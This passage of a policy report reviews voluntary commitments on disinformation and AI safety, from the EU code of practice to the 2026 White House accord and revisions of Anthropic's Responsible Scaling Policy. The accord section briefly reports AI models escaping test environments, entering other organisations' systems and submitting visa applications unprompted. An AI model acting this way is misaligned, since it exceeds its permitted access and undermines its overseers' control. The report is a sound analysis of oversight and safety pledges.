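Disinformation is harder to regulate because most of it is legal. The 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation contained 15 commitments on issues like political advertising, fake accounts and researchers' access to data. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed it that October, each choosing which commitments to accept.

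An advisory group of journalists, academics, fact-checkers and consumer organisations set up by the Commission dismissed the code before anyone had signed it. According to the European Federation of Journalists (EFJ, 2018), the group said the code had "no meaningful commitments", no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) was more favourable but confirmed much of this. It credited the code with some changes. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms labelled political advertisements and put them in searchable public libraries, which they had never done in the EU. Facebook carried about 444,000 such advertisements between March and September 2019, worth €31.5 million.

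Much of the other evidence was large numbers that were hard to interpret. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in three months, but this worldwide figure did not show what had happened in Europe. Of the platforms that had promised to define advertising about political issues, only Facebook did so. Researchers still found access to data "episodic and arbitrary". The signatories had promised to choose an outside body to review their progress but never managed to hire one.

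Voluntary membership created the collective-action problem economists had predicted. Signatories paid for safeguards that other platforms could avoid, and people spreading falsehoods could move to those platforms. Early in the pandemic, conspiracy videos about the virus spread on TikTok, which did not join until June 2020.

The Commission asked for a stronger code, and the signatories produced one in 2022. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it had 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and 34 signatories. It also specified what companies had to report, which addressed one of the main criticisms. But signatories could still decide which commitments to accept, and Twitter left the code in May 2023.

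### The measures companies dropped

The 2022 code was always meant to become part of the Digital Services Act. In January 2025, as that step approached, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they would accept. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the old and new lists for 11 services. The average service accepted 77 measures in 2022 and 53 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

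| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 |

Companies cut fact-checking measures the most, by 64%. Google dropped all of them for its search engine and YouTube, calling them neither relevant nor practicable. LinkedIn dropped them too, as out of proportion to its risks, although it had rated the risk from election misinformation as high in its own assessment. TikTok kept some but made them conditional on similar companies doing the same, so one company's withdrawal could set off another's.

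Some cuts matter less than the count suggests. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising, saying they did not allow such ads. Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban also needs checking, since political actors had recently got around TikTok's. A company can also continue a practice it no longer promises. Even so, the companies had accepted these measures when nobody could enforce them and gave up almost a third of them just before auditors were due to check compliance. This timing fits the trade-off between breadth and enforcement that Kirkebø and Langford found.

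The code still covers much more than it did in 2018, so the companies undid only part of its growth. However, many of the remaining measures concern reporting and how the code is run. Some companies had also been careless about reporting before the conversion. The European fact-checking network EFCSN (2025) found that Google and YouTube had written "not subscribed" in the fact-checking part of a report covering a period when they were still signed up to most of the fact-checking measures.

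### What changes when a voluntary code joins a law

On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code's conversion, which took effect that July. Euronews (2025) reported that the code covered all the major platforms except X. Companies still don't have to sign the code or accept every measure, but the conversion changes three things for the largest services.

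The companies have to pay independent auditors to check each year whether they have kept the commitments they accepted. If the auditors find a failure, the company has a month to act on their recommendations or explain why it has not. The audits give companies a reason to accept fewer commitments. LinkedIn's cuts reduced the number of measures an auditor has to examine from 99 to 47.

The code also becomes a benchmark for complying with the Act, which requires very large services to assess and reduce the serious risks they create but does not specify exactly how. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), full adherence to the code may count as a suitable way to do this. If a company refuses to take part without a good explanation, the Commission has a reason to examine its compliance more closely.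 In practice, a company that stays out has to show that it is doing something else that works.

Finally, there are penalties, though they are for breaking the Act. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €6 billion for a company with sales of €100 billion. It can't fine a company simply for dropping a measure from the code. (The EU later combined a voluntary code with a binding law again for general-purpose AI models.)

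The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Act. It found that X had misled users with its paid blue check marks, kept an inadequate library of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. X has challenged the decision. Twitter had helped to introduce advertisement libraries and researcher access under the 2018 code. By the time it left the code in 2023, the Act had made versions of both compulsory for very large platforms, so it still had to provide them. This is the clearest ratchet in the history of the two codes, but it required a law, and the fine did not concern hate speech or fact-checking.

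Enforcement of the commitments themselves has depended more on reports. In March 2026, the European Commission announced that signatories had published their first reports since the conversion (*Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026). In July, *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. The fact-checkers generally rated their work with Meta and Google as good or fair and their work with TikTok as poor. They rarely learned whether a platform had labelled a post or shown it to fewer people because of their checks.

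Botan concludes that the cooperation is largely symbolic, which would make it a case of decoupling. That may be too harsh on Meta, given its ratings. The ratings for other companies are based on very few respondents, since only four had agreements with TikTok and two with YouTube. But the lack of data is itself a problem, because no one outside the company, including the fact-checkers, can tell whether the promise has any effect.

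### The United States without such a law

American companies made similar promises at home, where the First Amendment sharply limits the government's power to regulate speech and Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. A 2025 law gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, but no comparable federal law covers hate speech or disinformation.

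Some voluntary practices grew anyway. In 2010 Google began publishing the number of requests it received from governments to hand over users' data or remove content. Twitter followed in 2012. Several other large companies did so in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance gave them a reason to show how much user data they gave governments. These transparency reports at first covered only government requests. In 2018 YouTube and Facebook began publishing figures on a subject that was more embarrassing for them, how much content they removed under their own rules.

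Voluntary transparency reporting was easy to abandon. After Musk bought Twitter, the company published no full transparency report until September 2024. California had passed a law in 2022 that required large platforms to report on how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The state agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large platforms to publish moderation reports twice a year.

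The shared database of terrorist content grew more steadily. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share "hashes", digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a copy of an image or video without exchanging the file. If Facebook removed a recruitment video and added its hash, YouTube could find the same video on its own service and decide whether to delete it. In 2017 the companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to run the project. The database held about 40,000 hashes at the end of that year and more than 300,000 by 2020.

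A database like this grows even if its rules never change, so changes to the rules are better evidence of a ratchet than its size. At first it mainly covered material linked to groups on a United Nations sanctions list, most of them Islamist. In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The companies then added a procedure for sharing hashes of attackers' own footage, whatever their ideology. In 2021 the forum decided to include attackers' manifestos and some terrorist publications. More than 20 companies have joined.

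No American law required any of this, but governments elsewhere applied strong pressure. The EU had been pressing the companies over terrorist content before they announced the database, and since 2022 it has required platforms to remove such content within an hour of an official order. Sharing hashes also has two advantages that fact-checking lacked: it makes the work cheaper for each company, and few customers or politicians defend terrorist videos.

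Facebook started paying outside organisations to fact-check posts in December 2016, after criticism of its role in that year's presidential election. It reduced the reach of posts they rated false. The programme eventually covered more than 60 languages. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would end it in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers were too politically biased. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Donald Trump, who had long accused the platforms of censoring conservatives, took office thirteen days after the announcement.

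Later that month, Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking commitments in the EU. The contrast suggests that the Digital Services Act discouraged withdrawal there, but the comparison does not isolate the law's effect. Meta also initially kept the programme in many countries without such a law, and it reserved the right to reconsider its European commitments. Google dropped its fact-checking measures in the EU despite being subject to the same law. The Act seems to have slowed some retreats without preventing them.

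### Whether more moderation is an improvement

A stricter promise to remove speech can harm people who have done nothing wrong, whereas advocates of farm welfare reform usually agree that a stricter promise is better for the animals. ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, objected in *New Code of Practice on Disinformation fails to provide clear commitments* that the Commission was pressing companies to guess what the authorities wanted and comply to avoid harsher rules. A government might in this way get a company to delete a statement that the government could not lawfully ban, and the statement's author would have no law to challenge in court.

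The shared terrorist database carries a similar risk. If one company wrongly adds a news report or a recording of a war crime, others may delete it too, and outsiders can't inspect the database to find the mistake. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels".

Supporters of the hate speech code reply that it never gave governments power to remove anything. EUbusiness sets out the argument that the code is voluntary and can't be used to make companies take down lawful speech. That argument is right about the code's formal powers but doesn't answer the point about informal pressure. The companies also checked reports against their own rules first, and those rules can forbid speech that the law allows. The code itself contains a better reply, that hate speech makes other people less willing to speak. If threats drive a Roma activist off a platform, leaving the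 threats online has also reduced free expression. The official tests didn't measure how much speech is lost to removals or to hate speech.

The American government has sided with the critics. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it called censorship of American viewpoints. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that took part in the 2022 hate speech test.

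In one respect, the binding law protects speakers better than the voluntary promise did. The 2016 code gave people no right to an explanation or an appeal when a company deleted their posts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post, handle complaints about the decision and cooperate with independent bodies that settle disputes. Regulators also treat excessive removal as a danger. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes the first official report on the risks from very large platforms, which lists harm to freedom of expression alongside the spread of illegal content. A company that deletes too much could therefore breach the Act, even though it would get a perfect score for removals in the hate speech tests.

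## Scored audits of AI companies' joint pledges

The European Commission published seven rounds of tests of its original hate speech code, but the White House published none for the AI promises it obtained from companies in 2023. Academics and campaigners have scored the companies instead, mostly using what the companies chose to publish about themselves.

### Eight promises and sixteen companies

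In the July 2023 text, companies made eight promises. Two were about safety. Companies would test models for dangerous abilities before release and share information about risks with governments and each other. Two were about security. Companies would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it without safeguards. The other four promises were to label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what the companies' models could and couldn't do, research harms such as bias, and develop AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

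Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the original seven companies in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so a company could no longer avoid testing because it trailed the industry leader. But it could still release a smaller model to millions of people without testing it if it had already built a more powerful one.

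*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, is the first comprehensive audit of these promises. It divides the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company gets one point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 show that it did what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis do not count.

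Two of the researchers scored every company separately, making 480 decisions each, and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team then settled the rest. Coin tosses would agree about half the time, so the promises left a lot of room for judgment. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a gap of that size between two companies means little.

| Joined | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
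| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The paper lists Adobe at 37%, but its averages only work if Adobe scored 50%.)

The average for all sixteen companies was 53%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. One passage in the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. The next weakest promise was to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34%. That is surprising, because companies that offer such rewards need to publicize them for them to work.

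Companies scored better on promises that required little. All sixteen got the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Every company also reported what its models could do, though such reports are hard to distinguish from advertising.

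The average also depends on how the researchers treated promises that didn't apply. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produced any. Without that promise, the average falls to about 47%. But companies that mostly used other firms' models scored zero on protecting model weights because they had little to protect.

### Early signatories and late ones

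The gap between the July and September groups resembles the one in Climate Challenge, the electricity companies' programme, where late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. Both AI groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the difference. It is a more plausible explanation for Apple's result, since Apple had only five months.

But the early signatories also differed from the later ones in other ways. All except Inflection belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, and these six members had the six highest scores. Inflection signed in July 2023 and scored no better than the weakest September signatories. It is a poor test case because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024, but its result shows that signing early doesn't guarantee a high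 score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. If so, the high scores partly reflect selection, as in the pollution programmes.

### What a disclosure score can measure

A company that locks up its model weights but publishes nothing about it scores zero, while one that publishes a strict policy its staff ignore gets full marks. The scores therefore can't show decoupling between policy and practice. They also penalise secrecy even where it might be sensible, since a full description of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight headings, so a low score on the others doesn't prove that they broke their word.

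Some errors favour the companies. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere, because promises to "advance privacy" or "protect children" don't specify how much is enough.

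The scores also have no baseline. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 before July 2023, so a point for testing in 2024 doesn't show that the promise changed anything. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review was also limited, because it relied on the companies' own accounts. A year after the first promises, the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on testing, labelling and safety research, and less progress on sharing information and public reporting.

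Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The White House assigned nobody to monitor them or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did because of them. They also want more precise wording, and different commitments for companies that build models and companies that only use them. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, which still had no monitor.

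### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was much easier to check. They told the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards those models need. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

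This was stricter than the White House text, which had no deadline and never required a company to hold a model back. It was also more international, with signatories from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Its scope was narrower, because the frameworks covered severe risks but not matters such as bias.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit, so these three had largely promised what they were already doing. The deadline probably had more effect on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published frameworks in the ten days or so before the Paris summit ended. These companies might have written frameworks eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the promise.

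Other companies produced less. Elon Musk's xAI published an eight-page draft that covered only models it hadn't begun to develop. xAI promised a full version within three months and took about six. The week after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), which models its campaigns on the cage-free ones, announced that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises. It warned that they could improve their reputations with promises they didn't keep. The group exists to press companies for such policies, but anyone can check whether a company has published one.

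At least one signatory, the Chinese developer Z.ai, had still not published a framework by June 2026, long after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai had signed in Seoul under its old name, Zhipu. The institute also told Mistral, the French signatory, to publish a full framework. Apart from a bad grade, neither company appears to have been penalized for missing the date.

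### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes its index about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire the institute sent to the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

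| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, 2026 | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

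Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower grade, three received the same grade and only Meta received a higher one. Every company's lowest grade, or joint lowest, was for "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling much more powerful AI. The highest grade in that category was a D+.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also gives the experts more evidence for a higher grade. The grades therefore partly measure openness, as Wang and colleagues' scores do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

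The index and the White House audit also measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked companies against their own promises, while the institute's experts graded them against an absolute standard of safety. A company could keep every promise and still fail the index if its promises were weak.

Most relevantly, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, whose strictest promise was of this kind. Some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do, an escape clause much like TikTok's on fact-checking.

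The same companies had been calling publicly for a pause. This looks hypocritical, but the theory of lone pledgers also predicts it when no binding rule is achievable. Hypocrisy and fear of losing business would produce the same documents, so the index can't be used to distinguish them.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their older bans on military uses of their models and looked for defence work. These reversals are evidence that a published restriction isn't hard to undo.

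Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published longer, fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But the Future of Life Institute found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. By the four measures of growth, the frameworks widened in scope while their most demanding promise weakened.

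In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that AI companies had quietly backed away from safety protocols. The report was about this index, and its guest was a journalist from Axios, which had also covered the index in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index and both news reports rest on the same review, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence that companies retreated.

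The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When the new index came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, arguing that their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

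These views could easily lower the grades, especially for existential safety, where a reviewer who thinks no company has an adequate plan won't give any of them a good mark. They matter less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. Readers can still disagree about whether a change was a retreat or a sensible correction.

### The accord of September 2026

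On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (That is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Reports also call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
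2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed accidents in which models got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems, which explains the accord's wording on break-ins. The 2023 promises focused on testing models before public release, and would not have covered harm a model caused during testing.

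Under the accord, companies "should" put the four layers in place, whereas the 2023 text uses "commit". The difference may not matter much, because the signatories also committed to the measures whether or not they became law. But a company that skips a step could argue that it only accepted a recommendation.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Eight subjects, from weapons to bias and image labels | Severe risks from the most capable models | Controls on frontier models, including during training |
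| Stringency | Inside and outside testing, with no pass mark | Published thresholds, and no release above them | Internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Coverage | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies at first | 6 companies |
| Bindingness | No deadline, monitor or penalty | A deadline for publication, but no penalty | Deadlines added later, but no penalty |

Eleven of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House promises are missing from the accord. All six of its signatories had made pledges before, five in the White House promises and xAI in Seoul. The smaller number matters less than it seems to, because the signatories include the developers of most of the leading American models. Companies like Salesforce and Adobe were never a large source of the risks the accord addresses, though the absence of Amazon and Microsoft is harder to excuse.

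Stringency rose in some respects and fell in others. An outside auditor partly fills the gap that Wang and colleagues identified, since somebody would at last be checking. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish the results. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which did not work well for TRUSTe's privacy seals. The accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A company has to fix the problems its auditors find, but the four layers don't require it to stop while it does so.

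Protection of model weights, the weakest area in the 2023 audit, isn't among the four layers either.

The accord creates no new legal duty, and nobody enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, the agency that had turned broken privacy promises into legal cases. The FTC can act against a deceptive claim whether or not the president mentions it, but companies might reasonably conclude from the omission that it won't act soon.

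A few months earlier, in June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access by applying export controls to them, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. So the accord probably lacked a penalty by choice, not because the administration had no power over the companies.

The people involved disagreed about whether the accord was a beginning or an end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, judged that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. The text allows either reading, since it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an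 Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The first two months

The administration moved quickly to give the accord a body to help carry it out. By 4 October, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Nobody had created such a body for the 2023 promises.

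The task force took its first action after an accident at Anthropic. A model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October the task force adopted a charter and told AI companies to report such incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord's four layers don't include incident reporting, so this was a new demand within three weeks of the signing. But it came from the government in response to an accident, so it's weak evidence that the accord itself was leading to further demands.

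On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the December and January deadlines for the four layers. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls them "official" and the accord "nonbinding". The second description seems more accurate because, as LaCasse also notes, nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

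No deadline had passed by 5 December, so there was nothing to audit yet. Even after January, outsiders may learn only that each company has hired an auditor and set up a committee. To judge whether the accord had changed anything, they would need to know what the auditors found and whether a company ever delayed a model because of it.

Companies kept making new joint promises. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. It is unclear whether they bind anyone, and they would be even harder to score than the 2023 promises.

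## Successive versions of AI companies' own safety policies

A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes, whereas a joint pledge stays as signed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Comparing these versions avoids some of the problems of comparing companies that made pledges with companies that didn't, because the company and the subject stay the same.

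The method is to compare each version of a policy with the one before it and label every change. A change is broader if the policy now covers more risks or models, stricter if it demands more, weaker if it demands less, and vaguer if it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has complied. Some changes get two labels. For example, in 2024 Anthropic replaced a fixed list of tests with a duty to make a convincing case that a model was far from dangerous. This is vaguer, but it may also be stricter, because a model can pass every test on a list and still be dangerous. It doesn't make sense to add up the labels, because one dropped promise can matter more than ten new reporting duties.

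### Anthropic's conditional promises

The original policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put in place a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and deliberately left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it didn't yet know what safeguards much more capable models would need.

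The policy implied that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The company called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But the first version already contained an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception now covered ordinary competition, although Anthropic promised that if it used the clause it would also press the American government to regulate.

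The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to mark the other early changes.

| Version | Broader or stricter | Weaker or vaguer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive no longer triggers safeguards automatically |
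| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |

Version 2.0 came with a list of requirements that Anthropic had missed in the first year. One set of tests had finished three days late, and tests in another area weren't designed to give the promised safety margin, which was meant to catch a model well before it became dangerous. The new version extended the deadline and replaced the margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic's reasons were sensible enough, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. Still, Anthropic responded to both lapses by relaxing the requirement it had missed, and a company can easily improve its compliance record that way.

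Anthropic published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated the level 3 safeguards. An outsider could reasonably suspect that the company had weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mostly from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one.

The level 3 safeguards are the best evidence in this history that the promise changed what the company did. They include classifiers, separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those about chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't establish that its model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it acted as if the model had. By the company's own account, the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers. Outsiders can't confirm that from the classifiers alone, though they can try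 to get past them. Since the safeguards were ready in time, nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its safety policy. The new version kept the safeguards already in use but changed most of what the company had promised for more capable models.

| Dropped or made conditional | Added |
|---|---|
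| The implied promise to pause | Risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some models that only staff use |
| Security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a state, now a recommendation to the whole industry | A public roadmap of safety goals, which aren't binding |
| A written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model able to do a junior researcher's job | A promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it costs about the same |
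| Radiological and nuclear weapons as listed risks | Sabotage by the company's own AI systems as a listed risk |

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold that would have required a written case on AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then abolished that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

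Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It argued that the level of risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while careless rivals carried on, the rivals would set the pace of development. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was usually too ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Finally, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was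 "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined level 4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but says it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. The Opus 4.6 episode is consistent with that worry, and equally consistent with the less flattering view that Anthropic removed a duty just when it would have had to fulfill it.

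### How much the pause promise was worth

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls that one aim was to create urgency, because staff who know they can't train the next model without a safeguard will hurry to build the safeguard. According to Williams and Freund, he says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from implied promises to pause.

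The change in the policy's text is smaller than it sounds, because version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. Its commitments can therefore be compared with those in version 2.2.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Safeguards first, or pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
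| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Safeguards first, or pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | May lower its own | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Safeguards first, or pause | No duty to delay |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that Anthropic used to need a reason to relax, but now has to hold back only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals. AI companies are secretive enough that it will often lack such evidence. The new duties also apply only at a very high level of capability, where a model can take over or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team, whereas the old promise applied at every threshold.

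Critics also felt deceived because many people had understood the pause as binding. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. The complaint seems fair. A company that gets credit for a firm promise while relying on a footnote that makes it conditional gains some of the benefits of cover, even if it also does real work on safeguards.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they believed that if Anthropic had kept the promise and used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and explain why. They still object that Anthropic largely assesses its own work, that a report of high risk would cause less alarm than a pause, and that other companies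 might copy the retreat but not the new reports. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

The roadmap has one advantage over the old levels, because its goals have dates. Anthropic promised to build, by 1 January 2027, a way of attacking its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, but anyone can read the original wording and the date, which is more than the old level 4 offered.

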